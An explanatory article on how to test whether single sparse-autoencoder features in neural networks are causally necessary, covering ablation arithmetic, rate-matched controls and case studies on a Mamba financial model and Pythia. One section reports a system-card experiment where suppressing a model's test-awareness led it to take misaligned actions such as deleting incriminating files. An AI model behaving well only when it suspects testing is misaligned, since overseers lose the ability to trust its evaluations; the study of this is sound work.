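# Rate-matched controls and corrected necessity tests for claims about single features in neural networks

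## What a feature ablation shows, and why firing rate matters

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Much of the work on language models looks for *features*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that seem to correspond to something a person could name, such as French text or words beginning with S. To support a claim that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers usually *ablate* the feature, meaning they switch it off, and see how the output changes. Ablation often changes the output, but this may only mean that the feature is active very often. A *rate-matched control* is another feature, active about equally often, that is ablated in the same way for comparison. Most tests of single features against such controls date from 2026, and most appear in preprints on small or mid-sized models.

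### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's activations. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, and each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much larger set.

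A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns such a stock of directions. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe, an encoder turns the activation vector *a* into one non-negative number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

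â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero; W, b and c are learned parameters. The vector dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, with length one, and fⱼ is the feature's activation on that token. Training minimises the squared difference between *a* and its reconstruction *â*, plus a penalty on the sum of the f values that pushes most of them to zero. A feature *fires* on a token when its activation is above zero, and its firing rate is the fraction of tokens in a stated corpus on which it fires. Some papers call features "latents". The full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training uses no concept labels; people add them afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which a feature fires most strongly.

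### The ablation, step by step

The reconstruction is never perfect, so *a* = *â* + *e*, where *e* is the reconstruction error. To ablate feature j on one token, the researcher subtracts its contribution and leaves the rest alone:

a′ = a − fⱼdⱼ

All the other features keep their values, and *e* stays in place. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on *a′* and compares the output with that of the untouched model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the same operation as setting the feature's activation to zero while adding the error term back. Without the error term, the output would change even with no feature removed, so the measured effect would include the autoencoder's own error.

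Two consequences of the formula matter later. The length of the removed vector equals fⱼ, so a feature that fires strongly gets a bigger edit. And on a token where the feature is silent, the edit is zero. (This second fact fails for *mean ablation*, a variant in which the researcher replaces fⱼ with a reference average, so that silent tokens change too.)

Researchers can measure the effect of an ablation in several ways. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A logit is a token's raw score before conversion to a probability. Makelov and colleagues use the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong name, because it is more sensitive than accuracy and reveals components with a consistent but minor role. Chanin and colleagues subtract the average logit of the 25 wrong letters from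 the logit of the right one. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions before and after the ablation. It covers every possible next token, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the ablation made the predictions better or worse.

### Correlation, contribution, necessity, selectivity

We can observe that a feature fires mostly on French text without intervening on the network, but this shows only a correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlational evidence does not in general determine the effect of an intervention. In their simplest example, two activation coordinates always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate correlates perfectly with the output, but editing it does not change the output.

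Guo and colleagues also give a real case. Google's language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance score computed from natural text ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, while ablating the top-ranked one barely changed it, even though that edit was four times larger. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their aggregate results, so it illustrates that the score and the effect of ablation can disagree but doesn't measure how often they do.

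The lower-ranked feature *contributes* to the output, in the sense that removing it changes the output, and here its contribution had counted against the right answer. *Necessity* is the stronger claim that the model does the behaviour worse without the feature. The difference matters when the right answer has a large lead. If a feature adds 0.3 to the logit of the right answer, and that answer leads its nearest rival by 4, ablating the feature changes the logit but the model still gives the right answer. Whether a paper should then call the feature necessary depends on how much impairment its test requires, and a small average rise in loss is a weak requirement.

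Necessity tests can also miss a real dependence when a feature's label covers more cases than the feature fires on. In an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that looked like a good detector of words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on spelling that word, and the effect vanished once they projected the S direction out of the feature. Ablating the S feature on "short" changes nothing because the feature is already at zero, so that null result is not evidence that the model doesn't need first-letter information there.

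*Selectivity* is comparative. A selective ablation affects the claimed behaviour more than other behaviour, and more than ablating comparable features does.

### Where the word "selectivity" comes from

The term comes from work on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. An expressive probe can score well by memorising which words have which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe on those labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly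 the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still defines selectivity this way.

Later work has used controls to rule out a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given intermediate state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still predicts the label. The probes trained on unshuffled labels outperform this control in all 50 cases. Matching features on firing rate follows the same reasoning.

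A control can still mislead if the assumption behind it is wrong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and so would have ranked as the least selective, which conflicts with the paper's other evidence. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that activations hold no information about random labels. Control features carry a similar risk, because a feature drawn from the same dictionary may itself support the target behaviour.

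In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased from BERT, an earlier language model, every direction from which a linear classifier could read a grammatical property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Erasing dependency labels (the grammatical relation of each word to another) removed 738 directions and cut accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions cut it almost as far, to 12.31%, so the drop is weak evidence of an effect specific to dependency labels. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much better, because erasing it removed 264 directions and cut accuracy to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.65%.

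In a further control, confusingly also named selectivity, they gave the erased labels back to the model, retrained the later layers, and checked whether performance recovered. It did for coarse part of speech (97.26%) but only partly for dependency labels (73.78%), which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too. Elazar and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's control for this purpose because a probe learns random labels by recognising words. Erasing what that probe uses therefore erases word identity, which any word-prediction task needs.

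### How firing rate enters the average

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on each of N tokens separately, and reads the change in loss at the token just edited. Where the feature is silent the edit is zero, so the change is exactly zero. Only the n tokens on which the feature fires add anything to the total. Hence

average effect over the corpus = total effect / N = (n / N) × (total effect / n) = firing rate × mean effect when active

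If feature A fires on 2% of tokens and ablating it there raises the loss by 0.05 nats, its average effect over the corpus is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 nats. If feature B fires on 0.1% of tokens and ablating it there raises the loss by 0.5 nats, its average effect is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 nats. By this average, B looks half as important as A, although ablating B has ten times the effect on the tokens where it fires. Ablating A where it fires multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.95, while ablating B where it fires multiplies it by about 0.61.

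The corpus average measures how much ablating a feature increases the loss overall, and the mean when active measures the increase per firing. Both are valid, but the corpus average is misleading as evidence that a feature is special, because it depends on how often the feature fires. Suppose the control for A is a randomly drawn feature C that fires on 0.01% of tokens, and ablating it also increases the loss by 0.05 nats per firing. C's corpus average is 0.000005 nats, and A's is 200 times as large only because A fires more often.

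Dividing by the firing rate gives the mean effect per firing, but this estimate is noisier for rare features. In a corpus of 100,000 tokens, A fires 2,000 times and B only 100 times. If the effects vary equally from token to token and the firings are independent, the standard error of B's mean is about 4.5 times as large. Ranking thousands of noisy means will put some large values at the top by chance, so the ranking needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

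### Effects on later tokens

The identity leaves out an ablation's effects on later tokens. Attention, which moves information between positions, can carry a feature's contribution forward, so ablating the feature at one token may change the loss twenty tokens later, where the feature does not fire. When a researcher ablates a feature throughout a text and averages the change in loss over all tokens, those where the feature does not fire can contribute too, and the corpus average can be larger or smaller than the product.

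On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that roughly a third of the features they had selected had a non-negligible estimated ablation effect on the answer, while a probe reading only the final position indicated little or no effect. Nearly all of these features never fired at the final position. Conversely, Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, attention has moved the first-letter information to the final position, and ablating anything at the original word has little effect. The same information can therefore appear necessary or unnecessary depending on the layer and position chosen.

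Guo and colleagues give a more general formula that covers effects across positions. To a first approximation, the ablation effect on the output is minus the feature's activation times the output's sensitivity along the decoder direction, summed over positions and averaged over prompts. They split this into a product of averages and a covariance, and note that the covariance can be the larger part for rarely firing features. Suppose feature B has an activation of 10 when it fires, and that each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on those tokens and has no effect elsewhere. The average activation is 0.01 and the average sensitivity is 0.00005, so their product is 0.0000005 nats. The true average effect is 0.0005 nats, a thousand times larger. Nearly all of it comes from the covariance, because the feature is active exactly where the model is sensitive to it.

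### The selectivity contrast

To test selectivity, let T be the mean rise in loss on target tokens (French words, say) when the researcher ablates a feature, and E the mean rise on all other tokens. Write D = T − E. With K control features, the selectivity contrast is

S = D(feature) − [D(control 1) + … + D(control K)] / K

If ablating the feature raises loss by 0.030 nats on target tokens and 0.010 elsewhere, D is 0.020. If the controls average 0.012 and 0.008, their D is 0.004 and the contrast is 0.016. Subtracting E removes general damage, so an edit that raises loss equally on every token scores zero. Subtracting the controls' average D corrects for how sensitive the target tokens are to any disturbance, since loss rises more on some hard-to-predict tokens whatever the edit.

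*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a related statistic, D divided by its standard error. It counts a feature as supported when this ratio exceeds 1.96 and T is positive, then runs the same test on controls with similar firing rates and activation magnitudes. The condition on T is useful because an ablation that lowers the loss by 0.01 on target tokens and by 0.05 elsewhere gives D = +0.04, even though the model got better at the target.

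A rate-matched control can rule out the explanation that any feature firing this often would have done as much, but not the explanation that the result comes from *where* the feature fires. Suppose target tokens make up 1% of a corpus, and a feature fires on 80% of them and on about 1.2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 2%. Its control fires on 2% of tokens everywhere. Ablating either feature raises the loss only at the tokens where it fires, by 0.05 nats each. The feature then has T = 0.04 and E = 0.0006, so D is about 0.039, while the control has D = 0. This large contrast is real, because removing the feature does hurt the target most. But each firing has the same effect as a firing of the control, so the whole contrast comes from the feature's correlation with target tokens, which is why someone picked it in the first place. Showing that the feature does something unusual on target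 tokens requires comparing effects per firing on those tokens, or using controls that fire on them equally often.

Matching on firing rate also doesn't control for edit size, unless the researcher matches activation strength as well, and it doesn't control for geometry. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests features that researchers selected because their decoder directions align with a token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the model. That alignment alone might produce an ablation effect at any firing rate, so the paper matches controls on alignment. The median change in the token's logit was −0.0032 for the selected features and +0.00004 for the controls. Ablating the controls nearest in alignment also had some effect, most clearly in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, where geometry explains part of the result.

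A contrast near zero is harder to interpret than a positive one. The feature may be irrelevant, other features may compensate for its loss, the controls may support the same behaviour, or the test may be too weak to detect the feature's effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore does not treat failure on one such test as proof that a feature has no causal role. Weakness in the test is the easiest of these explanations to check. The researcher applies the same procedure to a positive control, an intervention that should have the effect, and sees whether the test detects it.

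## Market-regime features in a Mamba model: a withdrawn claim of specificity

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, retract a claim from an earlier version of the work that certain features in a small financial model mattered mainly in falling markets. When they chose the features by a rule that ignored the state of the market, ablating them had almost the same effect in falling, flat and rising markets. The paper gives both the old and new results, but the new ones are also flawed because most of the random features used as controls were probably inactive.

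### The model, the labels and the features

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. It reads a sequence in order and updates a running state at each step, with a gate computed from the current input setting how much of that input enters the state. Roy and colleagues trained a six-layer Mamba with 5.7 million parameters on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for fifty large companies in the S&P 500. The model uses 60 trading days of data on one stock to forecast its return over the next five days.

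A hidden Markov model, separate from the Mamba model, sorted the trading days into three market regimes using the S&P 500's daily return, its recent volatility, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. Roy and colleagues called the regime with the lowest average return "bear" (12.2% of days), the one with the highest "bull" (50.0%) and the remaining one "sideways" (37.8%). They then trained Top-K sparse autoencoders on the Mamba model's hidden states. These autoencoders keep the 32 largest feature values on each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty.

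### The claim and its withdrawal

In the earlier version, Roy and colleagues ranked the features of the deepest layer by their F-statistic, which compares how much a feature's average activation differs between regimes with how much its activation varies within them. Among the top 50, they ablated the features belonging to one regime, both on data from that regime and on data from the others. They measured the effect size as the change in the length of the internal representation. For the bear features it was 0.873, and the effect was 14 times as large inside the regime as outside it.

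The same version reported that a classifier could read the regime from the features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00. The classifier had two unfair advantages. Three of the model's inputs overlapped with the series used to make the labels, and the model had been trained to predict the label as an auxiliary task. With both advantages removed, F1 fell to 0.398. A logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from a Mamba with random, untrained weights scored 0.364. With only one of the advantages, F1 was no more than about 0.40, so the perfect score depended on having both.

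Roy and colleagues then repeated the ablations on the corrected model, choosing features by F-statistic, by the variance of their activation, by how active they were, or at random:

| How the features were chosen | Bear | Sideways | Bull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market label (F-statistic) | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Variance | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Activity | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Random | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.120 |

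The effect on bear days is only 2 to 4% larger than in the other regimes, even for the features chosen by label. Roy and colleagues withdrew the 0.873 figure and the 14-to-1 ratio.

The random row has the largest relative difference between regimes, with an effect on bear days twice that on bull days. With bear days as the target, D is 0.951 − 0.923 = 0.028 for the label-chosen features and 0.243 − 0.157 = 0.086 for the random ones, so the selectivity contrast is −0.058. Ablating the features chosen by activity had its smallest effect on bear days, so the random row is not enough to show that bear days are more sensitive to any disturbance.

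The negative sign means little, because the other three rows are close to a ceiling. The effects appear to be fractions of the original length, so a value of 1 would mean that nothing is left. The deepest layer has only 67 active features. If the sets contained 50 features, as in the earlier version, each included about three quarters of the active ones, and any two sets shared at least 33. The active features are also highly redundant, with an effective rank of about 2, which means that their activations vary along roughly two independent directions. Ablating almost any large set of them would therefore remove nearly the whole representation in every regime. Smaller sets would leave more room for a difference. Roy and colleagues say that they also ablated sets of 10 and 25, but the paper's tables give no separate effects for them.

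The firing rates are better evidence against the original claim than the ablations are. For each feature, Roy and colleagues computed how evenly its firing is spread over the three regimes, on a scale from 0 (it fires in only one regime) to 1 (it fires equally often in all three). The average in the deepest layer is 0.945. A feature that fires twice as often in one regime as in each of the others would score 0.946, so the typical feature has at most a mild preference. No feature in that layer scored below 0.30, the paper's threshold for belonging to a single regime.

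### Circular selection

Roy and colleagues label the F-statistic row of their table "tautological". They had chosen features whose activation differed between regimes, and then tested whether the effect of ablating those features differed between regimes. Features chosen this way tend to look regime-specific whether or not the model uses them in a regime-specific way.

Part of the reason is that ablating a feature makes a bigger edit when the feature is more active. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 7 on bear days and 0.5 on other days. It will have a high F-statistic, and ablating it will remove 14 times as much on bear days as on other days, even if no later layer uses it. Since this study measured effect size as a change in the representation, the ablation largely measured the activation a second time.

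Chance adds to the problem. Suppose that 1,000 features have no relation to the market regime, and that each feature's measured difference between bear days and other days has a standard error of one unit. The 50 features with the largest differences will average about 2.1 units. The same 50 will average about zero when measured again on new data.

Separate data therefore remove the chance differences, but here the separate data must come from different years. All fifty stocks share one label on a given day, and a regime lasts 47 days on average, so the 4,647 days that Roy and colleagues evaluated contain only 97 changes of regime. A random split would put the same crisis into both halves. Treating every stock on every day as an independent observation in an F-test is a related mistake, because tiny differences then become significant. The earlier version counted between 497 and 512 of the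 gate's 512 channels as carrying regime information, but in the corrected analysis the average gate value differs by only about one percent between bear and bull markets. For several layers, the earlier version even listed more "selective" features than active ones, which is impossible.

Testing on new data doesn't correct for the fact that ablation removes more where a feature fires more. A feature that really does fire more in bear markets will do so in the next bear market too. New data also don't reveal leaked labels. The earlier version's classifier scored 0.9997 on a held-out later period because inputs and labels overlapped in that period as well.

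A selection rule that ignores the label, such as choosing the features with the highest variance, deals with both the chance differences and the arithmetic because it doesn't favour features that differ between regimes. But the test then covers only high-variance features, which may be general ones, and would miss a few weaker features that respond only to bear markets. The variance row therefore weakens the evidence for bear-specific features but doesn't show that none exist.

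To look for them, a researcher could choose candidates by label in one set of years, ablate them in another, and measure the effect on the forecast instead of the representation. The controls would have to fire as often as the candidates on bear days, and the significance test would have to correct for the number of features screened.

### Random controls that were mostly inactive

The random row seems to show that the chosen features are important, since ablating them has an effect above 0.9, while ablating random features has an effect of 0.120 to 0.243. The gap in forecast error is far wider. Roy and colleagues found that ablating the active features of the last layer raised the forecast's mean squared error by 0.122, about 6,400 times the increase of 0.000019 from ablating the same number of randomly chosen features.

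Ablating a feature that never fires changes nothing, and most features in this dictionary never fire. Each layer has between 67 and 69 active features. The paper mentions dictionaries of 1,024 and 32,768 features but doesn't make clear which the ablations used. In the smaller one, a random draw of 67 features contains 67 × 67 / 1,024 = 4.4 active ones on average. In the larger one, the average is 0.14, and about 87% of draws contain no active features. The comparison is therefore between removing 67 active features and removing about four with the smaller dictionary, or usually none with the larger.

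The ratio would be very large even if no active feature were special. Suppose all 67 contribute equally to the forecast and their contributions add up. The error is squared, so removing all of them increases it 67² = 4,489 times as much as removing one. Averaged over random draws, the increase from removing all 67 would be roughly 200 times the control's with the smaller dictionary and 29,000 times with the larger. The observed ratio of 6,400 lies between these. This model is crude, but it shows that the difference in activity is enough to explain the ratio, since one set was active and the other mostly wasn't.

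Other figures in the paper also suggest that the control did almost nothing. Replacing the hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with no feature removed, increased the error from 0.00184 to 0.00236, which is 27 times the increase from ablating the random features. Removing random features does increase the error once the draw includes enough active ones. When Roy and colleagues removed a random tenth of the dictionary, the error was 0.00267, and when they removed three quarters, it was 0.00844.

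The 0.122 is also weak evidence of necessity, because the model had no forecasting skill to lose. Its R² on the full data is about −0.008, so always predicting the average return would have done slightly better. The ablation made the error about 67 times as large, which loss of information alone can't explain. The edit had pushed the forecasts far outside their normal range. If returns are recorded as fractions, the typical error rose from about 4 percentage points to about 35. Roy and colleagues therefore claim only that the active features are connected to the output. They also tried to rebuild the forecast from the active features alone, but failed.

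How misleading an unmatched random control is depends on the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different models. Almost no features were dead (never active) on GPT-2, but over 70% were on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They trace the difference to dimensions whose average activation is large compared with its variation from token to token. At the start of training, features that point away from the average activation get a negative input on every token, so they don't fire, and many never recover. A random control that is reasonable on GPT-2 could consist mostly of dead features on another model.

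The share of dead features also depends on the autoencoder's design. *WriteSAE* (2026), which trains autoencoders on the running states of models such as Mamba-2, reports 80% dead features with a standard design and 32% with an encoder adapted to the shape of those states. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), whose training procedure includes a term for reviving dead features, found at most 3 among 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints.

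Even with dead features excluded, the controls need firing rates similar to that of the feature under test. In the Top-K autoencoders of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nearly every feature fired at least once in a million tokens, but about three quarters fell below the paper's threshold for "near-dead", which it sets relative to the rate at which features would fire if all were used equally. A random draw from that dictionary would contain mostly rare features, and ablating them would have little effect on a corpus average.

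### A random-feature control at an AI developer

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with that language model, also uses random features as controls, but its design avoids the empty edit. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. They *steered* the model by adding a vector of fixed length to its activations at every token. The added vectors pointed in the opposite direction to features and other vectors related to fiction, fakery and testing. For comparison, the researchers steered along ten random features of the sparse autoencoder, using vectors of the same length.

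On 100 artificial scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave, the unsteered model took no misaligned actions (such as deleting incriminating files) and said in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test. Steering against each selected vector made such remarks less frequent. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective vectors, but for most of the selected vectors it was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. The random features reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

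The added vector has the same length whether or not the feature fires, so a dead feature produces as large an edit as an active one. Anthropic can therefore argue that the misaligned actions did not come from just any edit of that size. The argument is weaker for the four vectors that came from pairs of contrasting prompts, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths. The card doesn't mention matching on firing rate, and a direction that the model never uses may be an easy control to beat even at full length. Steering also changes tokens on which the feature did not fire, so the result shows what adding a direction can do, but not whether the model needs the feature when it runs normally.

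## Concept features in Pythia models, tested against rate-matched controls

When most features in a dictionary never fire, ablating randomly chosen ones changes almost nothing, so a fair comparison needs controls that fire. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses such controls to test features in Pythia, a family of small open language models built for research. It tests whether a feature that tends to fire just before a particular token also matters specifically for predicting that token. Ablation supported this for 45% of the features tested, against 0.5% of controls with similar firing rates and activation strengths. Much of this gap may arise because a control can match a feature's firing rate over the whole corpus but almost never fire where the token occurs.

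### How 600 features became 405

The experiment has four configurations, which are layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410M. For each one, the researchers trained a Top-K autoencoder with 6,144 or 8,192 features, of which 32 are active on each token. They used 1,200 sequences from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, with 60% for training the autoencoders, 20% for assigning each feature a concept and 20% for the ablations. The three parts are contiguous blocks, so they contain different articles.

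A "concept" here is a single token, namely the next token that the feature's firing most favours:

enrichment = P(next token is C, given that the feature fires) / P(next token is C)

If C follows 0.1% of all tokens but 5% of the tokens on which the feature fires, the feature's enrichment for C is 50. In the paper, a feature counts as associated with C when this enrichment exceeds 4.

The score is unreliable for rare tokens. If a feature fires on n of N tokens and catches all k occurrences of C, the enrichment is (k/n) / (k/N) = N/n, whatever k is, so a token that occurs three times can score as high as one that occurs three hundred times. In an early attempt, the top tokens of the twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times. The researchers therefore required a token to occur at least 60 times in the part of the text used for choosing concepts.

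They also checked that meaningless features score low. In each configuration they scored a random direction, a scrambled decoder direction, a noisy copy of a real feature's direction, and the feature that fired least often. All 16 scored 1.2 or less. This is a weak check, as they acknowledge, because even the noisy copies had almost none of the original features' enrichment (1.0–1.2 against 137–187). Some of the 16 may also have scored low simply because they fired often. Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the firing rate, so anything that fires on more than a quarter of tokens scores below 4 regardless of its meaning.

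Between 605 and 1,453 features per configuration passed the threshold, 4,490 in all. The researchers kept the 150 most enriched features in each configuration, for a total of 600. They excluded 191 of these because their concepts occurred fewer than 30 times in the ablation text, the minimum for the test, and another four because they had no eligible control, leaving 405.

For 118 of the 191 excluded features, the concept was the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurs 140 times in the text used for choosing concepts, all in one article, and never in the ablation text. The exclusions therefore favoured tokens that recur across articles. They did not favour stronger associations, since the excluded features had nearly the same median enrichment as the rest (52.6 against 55.4).

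### The result

The researchers applied the ablation test described earlier, using the occurrences of C as the target tokens. Under this test, a feature is supported if T is positive and T − E exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each feature has three matched controls from the same layer with different top concepts. The researchers scored each control on the selected feature's concept, not the control's own.

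| Configuration | Features tested | Features supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The difference of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.58. The interval is wide because many features share a concept and so don't provide independent evidence. For a proportion of 0.45, about 45 independent features would give an interval of that width.

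The threshold of 1.96 applies to one feature at a time. If no feature had a specific effect, about ten of the 405 (2.5%) would still exceed it by chance. Chance therefore can't account for all 183 supported features, but the evidence for a feature that only just exceeds 1.96 is weak. A Bonferroni correction for 405 tests would raise the threshold to about 3.8.

The 45% figure also covers only the most enriched features. The supported share is 55% among the ten most enriched features in each configuration and falls to 45% by the top 100. The experiment did not test the 3,890 features that passed the threshold but ranked below the top 150.

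### What changed after the first run

The researchers wrote down their analysis plan on 1 September 2026, before running any matched controls. It included a commitment to withdraw the claim if the interval for the difference included zero. The first run gave 0.46 for the features and 0.07 for the controls. They then changed the analysis in seven ways, already knowing that result, and the paper lists all seven:

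| | First run | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Concept chosen and judged on the same text | Separate text for each |
| Concept | Token on which the feature fires | Next token |
| Ablation | Erases the feature's whole direction | Subtracts the feature's own contribution |
| Standard error | Over tokens | Over sequences |
| Controls | One, similar in firing rate | Three, also similar in mean activation, with a majority rule |
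| Confidence interval | Resamples sequences as well | Resamples configurations and concepts |
| Features counted | 600 | 405 |

The control rate fell from 0.07 to 0.005, but the experiment can't show that matching on mean activation caused the drop, because the other changes were made at the same time and several of them would also reduce the rate. For example, a standard error computed over tokens is usually too small, because tokens in one sequence are not independent, and this lets more features and controls through by chance.

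The change in ablation method may matter most. Subtracting a feature's contribution has no effect at tokens where the feature does not fire. Erasing its decoder direction *d* removes (a·d)d, the activation vector's entire component along *d*, including what other features contribute. That component is rarely zero, so ablating a control in the first run also changed the activations at tokens where the control did not fire, including some just before the target concept.

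The supported share of selected features looks stable, at 0.46 in the first run and 0.45 in the final one, but the denominators differ. If untestable features are counted as unsupported, as the first run's denominator of 600 might suggest, the final share is 0.31. Neither comparison is quite fair, because an untestable feature has not failed the test.

The majority rule also reduces the control rate by simple arithmetic. A selected feature needs to pass one test, while its controls count as supported only if at least two of the three pass. If each control passes independently with probability p, the probability of a majority is

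3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.07, the first run's control rate, this is 0.014. Using three controls would therefore have cut the rate by four fifths even if they were no better matched than the original one. The paper also reports the result for the first control alone, which is a fairer comparison because the feature gets only one test. That control passes in 0.02 of cases, and the difference becomes 0.43, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.57.

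With p = 0.02, the formula gives 0.0012, or half a feature out of 405. The observed 0.005 is two features. Some excess is unsurprising because a feature's three controls share the same target tokens, so their results are not independent, but two cases are too few to measure the excess.

### Overall and on-target firing rates

The gap between 0.45 and 0.02 survives these corrections. Whether it shows anything special about the selected features depends on how often the controls fire before the target token, and enrichment gives a way to estimate this. By Bayes' rule,

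P(C | feature fires) / P(C) = P(feature fires | C) / P(feature fires)

Enrichment is a feature's firing rate on target positions, those before its concept, divided by its overall firing rate. A feature with the median enrichment of 55 fires 55 times as often on target positions as it does overall. A control with the same overall rate but no association with the concept has an enrichment of 1, so it fires on target positions about 1/55 as often as that feature.

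A dictionary that keeps 32 of 6,144 features per token has an average firing rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, the selected feature fires on about 28% of target positions and the control on 0.5%. The rarest concept tested has 31 target positions. The feature would fire on eight or nine of them, while the control would have an 86% chance of firing on none. Even with 100 target positions, it would have a 61% chance of never firing there. (The enrichment values come from the text used for selection, so the real contrast in the ablation text is probably somewhat smaller.)

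Guo and colleagues show that when decoder directions have length one, the squared length of the whole edit to a text equals the sum of the feature's squared activations over positions. A feature and its matched control therefore remove roughly the same total amount from the text, but the feature's edits cluster before the concept, while the control's mostly fall elsewhere. The control can still affect the target token through attention, but nothing makes that effect larger for the target than for other tokens.

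The first control passes in 2% of cases, or about eight of 405, when chance alone would produce about ten. This is consistent with the controls having no concept-specific effect. It is useful evidence that the test rarely passes a feature without such an effect, but it doesn't show how often a control that fired before the concept would have passed.

The paper does not match controls on how often they fire before the target. Requiring controls to have a different top concept probably makes the mismatch worse, because it excludes the features most likely to fire there. The comparison supports the paper's claim that enrichment predicts concept-specific effects better than overall activity does. It does not show whether the concept feature changes the prediction more than another feature would each time it fires before the target.

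Matching on-target rates would address this, but is hard. A control that matches both the overall and the on-target rate also has the same enrichment, which makes it a candidate for the same concept. It may support the same prediction, so a small difference between the feature and the control could mean that both matter. A control that matches only the on-target rate and has no association with the concept must fire on about 28% of all tokens, and few features in such a sparse dictionary do.

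A control that avoids the problem would subtract, at each token where the selected feature fires, a vector of the same length in another feature's decoder direction. The two edits would then have the same positions and sizes and differ only in direction. If the selected feature still did more damage to the concept, its direction would be the reason. Matching edit size matters too, because in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) a frequency-matched comparison changes sign after accounting for edit size.

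### Could the test have found an effect?

More than half of the selected features failed the ablation test. These features may have no concept-specific effect, or the test may have missed it. To check whether the test could detect such an effect, the researchers ran a positive control for each concept. They ablated the gradient of the concept token's logit with respect to the activations, which is the direction that raises the logit fastest. This should harm the prediction of the concept more than other predictions.

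In Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% of the gradient directions used as a positive control in layer 4 and all of them in layer 8, or 90% together, and none had the opposite effect. In Pythia-410M, the positive control failed. Ablating the gradient direction harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions in 19% of cases at layer 16 and 93% at layer 8. The researchers used the control only where this rate was below 10%, so it validates the test in two of the four configurations, both in Pythia-160M.

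The gradient describes the effect of a small step from the current activations, but ablation is not a small step. Ablation also removes the activations' component along the gradient direction, whatever its sign. If that component is negative before a concept token, removing it *raises* the logit. This may explain the reversals at layer 8 of Pythia-410M, although the paper doesn't test it. The ablation test can still detect effects in that layer, where it supported 42% of the selected features but only 7% of the gradient directions.

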